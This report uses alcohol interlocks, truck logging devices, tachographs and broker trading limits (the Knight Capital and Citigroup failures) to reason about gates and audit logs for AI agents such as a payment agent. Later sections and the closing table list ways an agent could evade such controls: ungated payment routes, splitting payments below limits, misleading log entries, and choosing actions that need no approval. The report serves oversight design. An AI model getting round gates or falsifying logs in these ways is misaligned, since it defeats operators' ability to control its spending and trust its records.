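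The driver also has to pass further tests on the road, typically every 20 to 30 minutes according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations. These retests can catch a drunk driver who had a sober friend start the car, or a driver who began drinking after setting off, both of whom a single test would miss. If the driver fails, the horn sounds and the lights flash until someone turns the engine off. The device can stop a parked car from starting, but it doesn't cut a running engine, because a sudden loss of power in traffic could cause the kind of crash the device is meant to prevent.

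A data logger records the date and result of each test, along with refusals and attempts to bypass the device. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* explains that manufacturers originally added the logger to catch engine starts without a breath test. The logger also records how much the engine runs. If a man who commutes 40 kilometres a day has barely started his car all month, he may be driving a different one. The log can't contain trips in the other car, but it gives the overseer a reason to ask about them.

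The driver takes the car to a service centre every 30, 60 or 90 days. A technician downloads the log, checks the mounting and wiring for signs of tampering, and calibrates the sensor with a gas of known alcohol content. If the driver misses the appointment, the device eventually locks the car. Some states also require a camera that photographs whoever gives the sample. The photographs can also help an honest driver by showing that someone else failed the test. Arizona requires a camera, satellite positioning and real-time reporting, so its authorities don't have to wait for the next service visit.

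### Who sets the rules and who runs the programme

In the United States, the federal road-safety agency NHTSA publishes model specifications, which states use when they certify devices. Europe has the EN 50436 series of standards. Part 1 covers devices for convicted drivers and sets tests for their accuracy, their resistance to manipulation and their performance between −40 and 85 °C. Part 2 covers preventive use, for instance in school buses, and makes the data memory optional. A bus company can therefore buy a gate without a log, which makes sense if no authority will read the log. Part 6 sets security requirements for the stored records, and each country or fleet operator decides whether to apply it.

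A court orders an interlock or a licensing agency offers it as an alternative to suspension, usually for six months to two years, according to The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*. A private supplier installs and services it, and the driver generally pays. In 2015 this cost about 60 to 160 dollars a month in the US, plus installation. Where suppliers compete, drivers may be able to choose among them, so a supplier has some commercial reason to be lenient towards the person it monitors. An AI vendor that both sold an agent and audited its logs would have the same conflict of interest.

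Researchers disagree about whether courts or a licensing agency should run interlock programs. Beck, Rauch and colleagues, in *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (1999), suggest that a single licensing agency may do better than the courts, which may lack the staff to monitor drivers. According to *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, courts will probably take a larger role because they can threaten jail. Maryland's experience suggests that putting a single licensing agency in charge isn't enough if the agency stops monitoring drivers.

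### Two trials in Maryland

Beck and colleagues ran the first randomised trial. The 1,387 participants had lost their licences after at least two alcohol-related violations in five years or three in ten, and a medical board had judged them recovered enough to drive again. For one year, 698 could drive only cars with an interlock. The other 689 received licences that banned driving after drinking any alcohol, and most had to report regularly to a probation monitor. The trial therefore compared a programme built around a gate with an instruction that usually came with human supervision.

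In that year, 17 drivers in the interlock group (2.4%) and 46 in the control group (6.7%) committed an alcohol-related violation, a reduction of 64% (95% confidence interval 37% to 79%). The state had to put about 24 drivers in the programme to prevent one recorded violation. The programme probably prevented many more drunk journeys than recorded violations, since estimates cited by Beck and colleagues suggest that people drive drunk at least 200 times for each arrest.

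Beck and colleagues counted everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, including the 14% of the interlock group who never met the terms and stayed suspended. The result therefore measures the effect of the whole programme, not the device alone. Counting people this way also avoids a common error in other studies, which compare people who agreed to fit the device with people who refused.

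Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions on drivers*, repeated the trial with 1,927 drivers and a two-year restriction. This time the risk of a new offence fell by only 36% while the restriction was in force. The programme's staff had changed completely, and almost nobody monitored compliance. Drivers who disconnected the device, refused retests or repeatedly failed the breath test faced no consequences, and after two years the agency sent them a letter congratulating them on completing the programme.

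Rauch and colleagues attribute the weaker effect mainly to the lack of monitoring. If they are right, the effect of a gate depends heavily on whether someone acts on its log. Their figures support this only in part. Among drivers who fitted the device, the risk of an offence relative to the control group rose from 0.38 in the first trial to 0.49 in the second. Among those who never complied and stayed suspended, it rose from 0.76 to 1.31, and their share of the group grew from 14% to 22%.

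When each group's risk is weighted by its size, drivers with the device account for no more than about a fifth of the lost benefit, while those who never complied account for more than half. Unread logs can't explain why people without a device reoffended more. A general loosening of enforcement might explain both changes, since suspended drivers would have noticed it too. The calculation is rough, because only five of the drivers who didn't comply in the first trial reoffended, and drivers chose whether to comply.

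### While the device is fitted, and afterwards

Results in the wider literature match those of the Maryland trials for the first period. Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy (2004) reviewed 14 controlled trials in *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism*. In every trial, drivers with interlocks reoffended less than the comparison group, though only the trial by Beck and colleagues was randomised. Elder, Voas and colleagues extended this work in their 2011 review, *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*. Across the 15 studies in the two reviews, The Community Guide gives a median 67% reduction in re-arrests while the device was fitted.

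That figure may be somewhat high, because drivers who accept an interlock may differ from those who don't, for example in how dependent they are on alcohol. But drivers who fitted one in the two Maryland trials had 62% and 51% lower risk than the control group, so selection probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

Most studies find no effect after the interlock is removed. In the first Maryland trial, 3.5% of the interlock group and 2.6% of the control group committed a violation in the second year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Willis and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting effect. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* quotes Elder and colleagues as saying that it is unrealistic to expect a lasting effect, but it also mentions two newer studies with more favourable results.

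The second Maryland trial is the main exception. In the two years after the restriction ended, drivers from the interlock group had a 26% lower risk of an offence. Rauch and colleagues suggest that two years of failed starts may have taught some of them not to drive after drinking, when one year had not been enough. This is possible, but the confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% reduction, and a single result that only just reaches significance shouldn't outweigh the earlier studies. An authority that wants the benefit to last should plan to keep the device on the car longer.

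### State laws and fatal crashes

Fewer arrests don't necessarily mean fewer deaths, and the early reviews had little evidence on crashes. A 2022 overview, *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, counts the review by Elder and colleagues as showing no reduction in crashes. Since those early reviews, the best evidence has come from comparisons of US states before and after they changed their laws. CrimeSolutions describes a study by Kaufman and Wiebe (2016), and CNN (2017) reported one by McGinty and colleagues. Teoh and colleagues published the most recent of the three.

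| Study | Years | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Wiebe | 1999–2013 | 18 states that required interlocks after every drink-driving conviction, and 32 that didn't | 15% fewer deaths in crashes involving alcohol |
| McGinty and colleagues | 1982–2013 | States before and after they passed mandatory or partial laws | 7% fewer fatal crashes with a driver at 0.08 or above under mandatory laws; about 2% fewer under partial laws |
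| Teoh and colleagues | 2001–2019 | Three types of law with no law | 26% fewer drivers at 0.08 or above in fatal crashes if the law covered all offenders, 20% if it covered repeat and high-alcohol offenders, 9% if only repeat offenders |

The three studies used different baselines, which explains some of the spread in their results. Many of the 32 states in Kaufman and Wiebe's comparison group had weaker interlock laws, whereas Teoh and colleagues used states without any requirement. Teoh and colleagues also compared drunk drivers in fatal crashes with drivers in fatal crashes that involved no drunk driver, in the same state and quarter. This is a good way to account for safer cars or changes in traffic, which affect both groups.

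A 26% reduction is still hard to attribute to the devices alone, because only convicted drivers have to fit one, many of them don't, and plenty of people in fatal crashes have no earlier conviction. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the prospect of paying for an interlock may deter drivers who have never had one. States may also have tightened policing at about the same time as their interlock laws, but the study had no consistent way to measure this.

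In ten states where at least half of the drivers in fatal crashes had alcohol test results, Kaufman and Wiebe found no significant difference between crashes with and without alcohol. If deaths fell equally in both, something other than interlocks may have caused the decline, though ten states are too few to settle the matter. Guohua Li, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told CNN that the effects in the study by McGinty and colleagues were quite modest. For mandatory laws, a benefit of around 7% to 15% seems easier to defend than 26%.

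Newer work mostly repeats these results. The 2025 review *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that 30 states require interlocks for everyone convicted of drink-driving, and it takes its figures on deaths from Kaufman and Wiebe and from Teoh and colleagues.

### How many drivers fit one, and how many tamper

In the first Maryland trial, 57% of the interlock group had the device installed. Another 23% signed a waiver saying that they had no car and would drive only cars with an interlock, 7% had a waiver for part of the year and a device for the rest, and 14% never complied. In the second trial, 56% had a device for the whole period and 22% never complied. Both programmes made relicensing depend on accepting the restriction, so participants had a strong reason to cooperate.

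*Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* reports that fewer than 10% of drivers choose an interlock when they can take a licence suspension instead. A suspension is cheaper, but CrimeSolutions cites research showing that more than half of convicted drink-drivers continue to drive while suspended. The Community Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on public health in the US, concluded in 2006 that low take-up was limiting the benefit of interlocks.

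Installation rates also depend on which drivers are counted as eligible. Rauch and colleagues describe a Florida programme in which 93% of eligible drivers installed the device. But drivers became eligible only after meeting other requirements, such as settling unpaid fines, and under a broader definition of eligibility the share could be as low as 43%. Reports on AI gates could mislead in the same way if a firm said that 93% of its registered agents run behind a gate but left out its unregistered agents.

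Stricter laws can create new ways to avoid interlocks. *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives*, published by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, reports that as Washington State's law became stricter, more drivers installed interlocks and fewer reoffended. But courts and prosecutors also reduced more charges to lesser offences that didn't require an interlock, so some of the drivers the law was meant to cover didn't have to use one.

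There is no equally reliable figure for tampering. Rauch and colleagues report disconnections in the second trial but don't say how common they were. Even a rate would be hard to interpret, because an engine start without a breath test could be a mechanic moving the car during a repair. Someone has to investigate each entry before counting it as tampering, and nobody in Maryland was doing so during the second trial. The log also covers only the car with the device, so it misses drivers who circumvent the interlock without tampering, for example by borrowing a spouse's car.

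Suppliers respond with tamper-resistant mountings, cameras, and systems that detect attempts to start the car by other means. Beck and colleagues acknowledged in 1999 that drivers could get around interlocks, especially older models, and expected newer ones to be harder to defeat. These improvements have no effect when a driver uses a car without an interlock. The main obstacles then are the restriction printed on his licence and the chance that a police officer reads it.

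### When removal depends on a clean log

Authorities can also use a log to decide when to remove the gate. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* reports that the number of lockouts, meaning starts the device refused because of alcohol, predicts who will reoffend after removal. Some states have therefore passed laws that extend the order after a set number of lockouts, or that require the last few months to be free of them. Under such a law, a driver with a two-year order who fails a test in month 23 might have to keep the device for several more months.

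The case for this rule is strong in principle. It keeps the device on the cars of the people most likely to drive drunk, and in the trials most of the benefit came while the device was fitted. But according to the same work, nobody had yet shown that extending the period helps in practice. It might not, because the rule also gives drivers a reason to keep the log clean by other means, such as driving another car after drinking. The record of engine use can reveal this, but only if the authority examines it along with the test results.

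The rule also requires the data to reach the people who decide. *Court-Mandated Treatment for Convicted Drinking Drivers* notes that treatment providers could use the recorded breath tests to tailor a patient's therapy, but that routinely giving providers the results may require new procedures. During the second Maryland trial, the agency fully restored licences whatever the log contained, which is the opposite of conditional removal.

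An operator might want a similar rule for the purchasing agent, raising its limit from 1,000 to 2,000 euros after six months without a refused payment. Six months without a refusal would be weaker evidence than a clean interlock log. If a convicted driver still had a habit of driving after drinking, the interlock would probably record it repeatedly over two years, but the agent may have received no suspicious invoices. The firm could send it suspicious test invoices before raising the limit.

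### The Intoxalock outage

In March 2026, a cyberattack hit Intoxalock, an Iowa company that supplies interlocks across the United States. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) reports that the attack blocked the company's back-end systems and left thousands of people unable to drive. CT Mirror (2026) puts the number at hundreds of customers in Connecticut and elsewhere, and reports that the company said on 22 March that it had resumed normal operations. Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026) describes a garage in Maine with a car park full of vehicles that wouldn't start for at least a week.

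During the outage, the devices could still test breath because the test takes place in the car. But Intoxalock temporarily couldn't calibrate them, and some Connecticut drivers need a calibration every 25 to 30 days to keep using their cars. Sober drivers missed their deadlines, and their cars locked. The interlock is a fail-closed gate that depends on one company's servers, even though it can check its condition without a network connection.

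A longer outage affects more drivers. If all drivers need calibration every 30 days and their appointments are evenly spread, an eight-day outage affects about 27% of them. A ten-day grace period would let all of these drivers keep driving, with sensors at most ten days overdue. They would still have to pass a breath test before each journey, so the extra risk would be small.

An operator can make the same distinction for an AI gate. If the gate's annual certificate expires during an outage at the certifier, the purchasing agent could keep making payments under the usual limits for a few days. If the gate can't check the supplier list, it should still hold the payment. An operator that treats both failures alike may stop every payment because a certificate expired.

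### From drivers to AI agents

Several features of the interlock would work for AI agents with little change. A gate can check a condition again during a long task, as the interlock's retest does, and hand over to a person when an abrupt stop would cause damage. A count of the payments passing through the gate can serve the same purpose as the interlock's record of engine use. If the firm receives 800 invoices a month but the gate suddenly handles only 300 payments, the auditor should check whether payments are reaching the bank by another route.

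The Maryland trials are also a good model for measuring results, because they counted violations in state driving records rather than starts the device blocked. An operator with 40 similar agents could give a randomly chosen half a stricter gate and compare losses in the bank's records. If the agents take thousands of actions a day, the operator might have an answer in weeks. In the second Maryland trial, it took about six years from the last enrolment for all the violations to reach the records.

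The effect after removal should be even weaker for an agent than for a driver. Some people may learn from two years of failed starts, but a language model doesn't change when a gate blocks its requests, unless someone trains it on the refusals or stores them in its memory. If the firm removes the gate, it should expect the agent to attempt the same payments.

An interlock differs from an agent's gate most in what it has to check. It checks one condition, which a technician can test with gas of a known alcohol content. The 1,000-euro limit is about as simple to check, but there is no such reference for "the repair was done" or "the price is fair". The interlock also controls only one physical path, the current to the starter, and programmes still lost much of their potential benefit because drivers had no device or used another car. An agent may be able to spend money through a payment service,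 a company card or a clerk who trusts its emails, and software can add another path more easily than a driver can get another car.

Each interlock record also belongs to one known driver, whose past results are some evidence of future behaviour. An operator may run fifty copies of an agent and replace the underlying model twice a year, so a clean log from March may be weak evidence about the model that makes the payments in April. Unlike a driver, an agent with a bad log can be retired and the same model launched under a new name within minutes, so the overseer has to attach the record to the operator.

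## Truck driving logs and limits on stock-market orders

An alcohol interlock both blocks and records, so it is hard to tell how much each function contributes. Two other controls come closer to separating them. Electronic logging devices record how long truck drivers work but block nothing, while stockbrokers' pre-trade controls stop orders before they reach the market. In the United States, the logs sharply reduced violations of the working-hours rules, but researchers found no fall in crashes. Trading controls have stopped enormous mistaken orders, but large losses have followed where a firm had no limit or set it too high.

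### What the device records

US rules allow most drivers of goods trucks to drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, after 10 hours off duty. Drivers used to write their hours in paper logbooks, which they could easily falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all of them have had to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the engine. It records when the engine runs, when the truck moves, how far it travels and roughly where it is. The driver enters what the engine data can't show, such as whether a two-hour stop was for sleep or unloading.

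When a driver passes the 11-hour limit, the log records it but the truck keeps going. A device could keep a parked truck from restarting until the driver has rested, much as an interlock does, but the US mandate doesn't require this.

The trucking company keeps the records, and drivers show them to officers at roadside inspections, as FreightWaves' *FMCSA drops rule requiring trucks maintain printed ELD manual* (2026) notes. The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), doesn't regularly receive them, so a driver who isn't inspected can break the limit without any official knowing. Employers may learn much more. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the mandate became the main basis of companies' own surveillance, because the required devices come bundled with other ways to monitor drivers.

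### Fewer hours violations, no fewer crashes

The best evidence on the mandate comes from *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021). Many of the largest trucking companies had installed ELDs years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study used eight of these companies as a control group for small companies, most of which had waited to install ELDs. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and 1 September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

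The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the affected group:

effect = (small companies after − before) − (large companies after − before)

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a harsh winter, then cancels out. The estimate would still be wrong if something other than the mandate had affected small companies more than large ones.

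Compliance with the hours rules clearly improved. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' early account of their results in MHL News, reports that before the mandate, 10.6% of inspections of single-truck companies found intentional hours violations. This fell to 8.0% in the first months of the mandate and to 6.0% after FMCSA began strict enforcement on 1 April 2018. The second drop suggests that penalties mattered as well as the device, though some drivers may not have installed one until then. The rate then levelled off at 5% to 6%, probably because inspections are rare enough that some drivers still take the risk.

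Crashes didn't fall. Single-truck companies had 11.6% more crashes a week than in the same months of 2017, while large companies had a slight drop that could be due to chance. After adjusting for freight volumes, the number of registered companies and the number of inspections, the researchers still found that small companies hadn't improved relative to large ones, and saw some signs that crashes at small companies had increased.

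Unsafe driving, which includes speeding and following too closely, may explain why. Inspectors recorded an average of 248 unsafe-driving violations a week at single-truck companies before the mandate and 356 after it, an increase of about 43%. The increase at large companies was 6.5%. According to the University of Arkansas, the study itself estimated a 26% increase for single-truck companies, alongside a 43% fall in hours violations.

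Most of these drivers earn more the farther they drive. A driver who used to break the rules by driving 12 hours at 60 miles an hour covered 720 miles. To cover the same distance in 11 hours, he has to average more than 65 miles an hour. Criminologists call this offence displacement, meaning that people commit less of a monitored offence and more of another.

The study doesn't prove that the mandate made roads more dangerous. It covers less than nine months after the start date, and the US Department of Transportation had forecast a modest benefit of 1,844 fewer crashes (about 35 a week nationwide) and 26 fewer deaths a year. Ordinary weekly variation could easily hide an effect of that size. Earlier US data, mostly from larger companies, showed about 12% fewer crashes among trucks with electronic recorders, but companies that bought recorders before they had to may also have been more careful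 in other ways.

CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* reports an analysis that found speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry in the eight months after strict enforcement began, compared with the eight months before. The analyst credits systems that report a truck's speed to its owner. The comparison has no control group, sets spring and summer against autumn and winter, and counts as "before" more than three months when the mandate was already in effect. Speeding could also have risen at the smallest companies while the industry-wide total fell. FreightWaves reports that the Department of Transportation has said other factors make it difficult to isolate the mandate's effect on safety.

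### Manufacturers that approve their own devices

Even a well-designed log depends on the honesty of the device's maker. FMCSA has kept a list of ELDs that vendors certified themselves. Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) notes that no independent laboratory had to test a device before sale, and that many devices sold under different names share the same faulty software. If the regulator removed one brand from the list, drivers could buy the same software under another name.

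Vendors sell the devices to the companies whose compliance the devices record, so they have the same conflict of interest as interlock suppliers. An honest vendor loses some business to one that offers to erase driving time that would show a violation.

In December 2025, FMCSA announced an overhaul of its process for vetting electronic logging devices (ELDs). According to CDLLife (2025), the agency would review each application's contact details, technical specifications and pictures, then compare it with lists of active, revoked and pending devices. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* reports that the agency had acknowledged a weakness that this comparison addresses, which is that vendors had been able to register revoked devices again. But Lockridge (2025), in *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*, notes that the agency still didn't require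 third-party certification. A reviewer who checks specifications and pictures may catch a copied application, but probably not a hidden function for editing logs.

Removals increased in 2026. The agency revoked 60 devices earlier in the year and another 121 in November, according to Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* and *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026). Officials said that some vendors let companies phone a support line to erase driving time while the truck was moving. In a government video, a driver makes such a call and gets a fresh 14-hour shift within seconds. Other logs compressed driving time so much that trucks appeared to travel at up to 130 miles an hour. At that speed, a log would record a 650-mile trip as five hours of driving, although it takes ten hours at 65 miles an hour.

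FMCSA didn't publish a reason for each of the 121 removals, and it reinstated one device within a week after the vendor corrected the deficiencies, so the removals can't all be counted as proven fraud. Companies have 60 days to replace a revoked device. Until then their drivers should use paper logs or logging software, so they often fall back on the kind of record that the mandate was meant to replace.

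The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants independent certification of electronic logging devices and regular reviews of those already on the market, according to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*. It also proposes that software scan the records for impossible distances and out-of-sequence file numbers, and that people examine whatever it flags. These checks would catch crude edits but miss a plausible rest stop invented by a vendor. To detect that, an investigator would need an independent record, such as a fuel receipt from 300 miles away.

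### The European tachograph

The EU has relied much less on manufacturers' own claims. Its main law on tachographs, Regulation 165/2014, requires national authorities to approve each model after an independent security evaluation. A sensor on the gearbox sends a protected signal to a sealed unit in the cab, and approved workshops inspect the installation at least every two years. Each driver has a personal card that stores a copy of his activities, so anyone falsifying a day's record has to make the card match the unit. The haulier must also regularly download the data from both.

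Drivers and workshops have nevertheless manipulated tachographs, usually by interfering with the signal from the sensor. To counter this, EU rules adopted in 2009 required new units to compare the sensor's signal with a second, independent source of data on the truck's movement. Newer "smart" tachographs also record satellite positions and can send a short radio message to officers at the roadside. The message includes signs of faults or attempted manipulation. Officers can use it to choose which trucks to stop, but it cannot lead to an automatic fine.

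The second source independently checks the sensor, much as the bank statement checks the purchasing agent's log. The tachograph is still only a log, so it doesn't stop a tired driver with a genuine card and an untouched sensor from continuing to drive.

### Blocks before an order leaves the broker

On the stock market, the law requires a gate. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether an order comes from a customer, from a customer's software or from the broker's own trading desk. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) summarises most of its requirements:

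- Controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, in total, for each customer and for the broker itself.
- They must also be reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, meaning those whose price or size is out of range, alone or over a short period, and apparent duplicates.
- The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year.
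- The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule also puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some checks that another registered broker performs. A hedge fund trading through the broker therefore can't raise its own limit or bypass the check to save time, so the gate is fully external to the fund. When the broker trades with its own money, however, it controls the gate on its own orders, and only the annual certification and the threat of enforcement keep the limit strict.

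### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, a router, took orders from customers and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, while handling 212 small customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market by mistake. The SEC traced the fault back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router.
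2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete. Nobody retested the old code.
3. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. On 1 August, orders with that signal reached the eighth server. The old code started up and, without its counter, kept sending orders.

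In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short, and it lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

Knight's gates were in the wrong place. They checked customers' orders before the orders reached the router, but the 212 orders were legitimate and the error arose after the check. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, which would have exposed the fault at once. An operator could add a similar check to the purchasing agent. If 30 invoices came in today and the agent has requested 300 payments, the gate should stop the payments, even if each is under 1,000 euros.

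Knight also had a limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it hadn't connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately. Instead, Knight relied on a monitoring screen that showed positions after the trades but didn't display the limits or raise an alarm. Senior staff noticed the large position when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

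Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts and which staff generally didn't read. When technicians later tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code there as well. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the router from the market.

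The annual certificate offered little protection. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not certify that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, but the reviews behind the certificate were also weak. The first review mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk traded on test data, and it fixed only that fault.

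Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to connect their limits.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

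Ten years later, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker made a simpler mistake. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth 58 million dollars but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for the value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth 444 billion dollars. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises market conduct in the UK, describes what followed.

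Traders at Citigroup couldn't override a hard block but could dismiss a soft one with a click. The mistaken basket triggered 711 warnings in a single window that showed only the first 18 lines. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates the firm's financial soundness, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The trader overrode the rest without scrolling down, then clicked "OK" in a final window that gave the remaining value as about 196 billion dollars, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

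| Stage | Stock orders | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | 444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | 248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | 7 billion |
| Suspended while trading | 242 | 163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | 24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | 1.4 billion |

The hard blocks worked as Citigroup had set them. One of them stopped any order for more than 2 billion dollars of a single stock. With 349 stocks, that limit allowed a basket of up to 698 billion dollars if its value was spread evenly enough. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket, set at 4 billion dollars at the time of the incident. Citigroup had not introduced that block in London, where it would have cancelled the whole order.

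The system had a soft block on the basket's total value, set at 100 million dollars. But a data feed was down, so the system displayed a warning that it couldn't find the value. The outage also affected the field that the trader used to check the basket's size. That field multiplied the number of units by a default price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. A fail-closed design would have blocked the basket until the price was available.

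A third limit, which suspended a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived, had become too loose. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% as a temporary exception in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it again until after the incident, more than two years later. A firm that raises its purchasing agent's limit for a busy December should give the higher limit an expiry date.

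Human monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it failed to escalate 284 alerts that arrived within six seconds. When European markets fell, the covering team phoned other desks and checked the news to find the cause. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and its warning email went out about 20 minutes after the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order. The episode lasted 14 minutes. The damage would probably have been much worse if the trading algorithm hadn't been designed to spread the sales over the day.

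Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failings especially serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. It also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately instead of following an order through all of them.

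Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup added a basket limit of 4 billion dollars in London and cut its single-stock limit from 2 billion to 250 million. These limits would stop a repeat of the same mistake, but they might not stop a trader who entered a basket of 580 million instead of 58 million. Only a soft block would catch that error, and users of coding agents dismiss such warnings as readily as the trader did. A lower hard limit for each trader, based on their usual order size, would catch more of these errors but also block some genuine large trades.

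### What carries over to agents

The truck study suggests that a log without a gate can change behaviour when someone fears the consequences of what it records. For an AI agent, that person is normally the operator, because a language model can't be fined. The operator may then improve whatever the overseer measures. If an auditor counts only unsigned payments above 1,000 euros, a busy purchasing department could have the agent split invoices to stay below that threshold, which would lower the count without reducing spending. The auditor should therefore also measure the outcome that matters, such as money lost to fraud, as Scott and colleagues did when they looked at crashes as well as hours.

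A log also prevents harm only if someone has time to act on it between the violation and the harm. An officer who inspects a truck in the twelfth hour can order the driver to rest before anything happens. At Knight, about 15,000 trades would have gone through in the ten seconds it might take someone to read one line of the log. This is the main reason trading is a closer model than driving for agents that act quickly and in large numbers. Software can also repeat a single fault thousands of times, while one driver's fatigue doesn't spread to other drivers.

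The comparison with stock trading is weaker for slow agents. The purchasing agent with 812 payments in March made about 26 a day, and a clerk could read all of them in a morning. For such an agent, a daily review of the log might prevent most repeated losses even with a simple gate. An operator with 10,000 actions a day is closer to the trading case, although Knight's router reached that number in about seven seconds.

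One could object that trading controls work because orders have a standard form. Every order names a security, a quantity and whether to buy or sell. Software can usually convert each order into a sum of money, add up thousands of them and compare the total with one limit. An agent may send an email, delete a folder and change a password, and no common unit measures the harm these actions could do. Stock orders also have to pass through a broker to reach an exchange, while an agent may have several ways to achieve the same effect.

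The objection is right about much of what agents do, so operators can't simply copy Rule 15c3-5 for every action. But the objection is weaker for payments, which have an amount and a payee, and a gate can count something in many other actions too. An operator could allow an agent to delete at most 20 files an hour or email at most five new recipients a day. Such a limit would stop a fault that repeats itself, as Knight's did, but it doesn't measure harm, since one deleted file may matter more than a thousand others. For single actions that could do serious damage and have no useful quantity to limit, such as changing an administrator's password, the operator still needs to require a person's approval or forbid the action.

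A standard form did not prevent Citigroup's error, in which a trader confused an order's quantity with its value. If an agent's payment tool has separate fields for the amount and the number of instalments, the gate should multiply the two before comparing the result with the limit.

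## Tampering, detection and penalties

Knight Capital and Citigroup lost money through mistakes and did not want their controls to fail, unlike the trucking companies that phoned a support line to erase driving time. An operator that would profit from a weaker gate or a log showing fewer violations can weigh the gain against the chance of being caught and the consequences. In the best-documented case, manufacturers, repair shops and owners disabled the emission controls on well over a million US diesel vehicles.

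### Who tampers, and with what

Tampering alters the gate or the log, while circumvention achieves the same effect by avoiding them. The table sorts examples of each by who does it and what they target, using the purchasing agent throughout.

| Target | Operator | Agent | Outside attacker | Overseer who looks away | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Switches it off for a busy week | Pays by a route without a gate | Causes an outage so that the gate fails open | Ignores reports that it was off | Credentials only at the gate, heartbeats, a second check at the bank |
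| Condition | Raises the limit or adds a false supplier | Splits one payment into several | Forges an invoice or steals a signing key | Signs grants unread | Outside consent to any change, running totals, grants bound to exact details |
| Log | Deletes or rewrites entries | Gives misleading reasons for a payment | Erases traces of a break-in | Never opens it | Outside checkpoints, an independent record, planted test entries |
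| Decision on which actions are gated | Reclassifies payments as routine | Picks a type of action that needs no approval | Supplies a tool with a harmless label | Accepts every exemption | Blocking by default, a dated list of exemptions that the overseer must approve |

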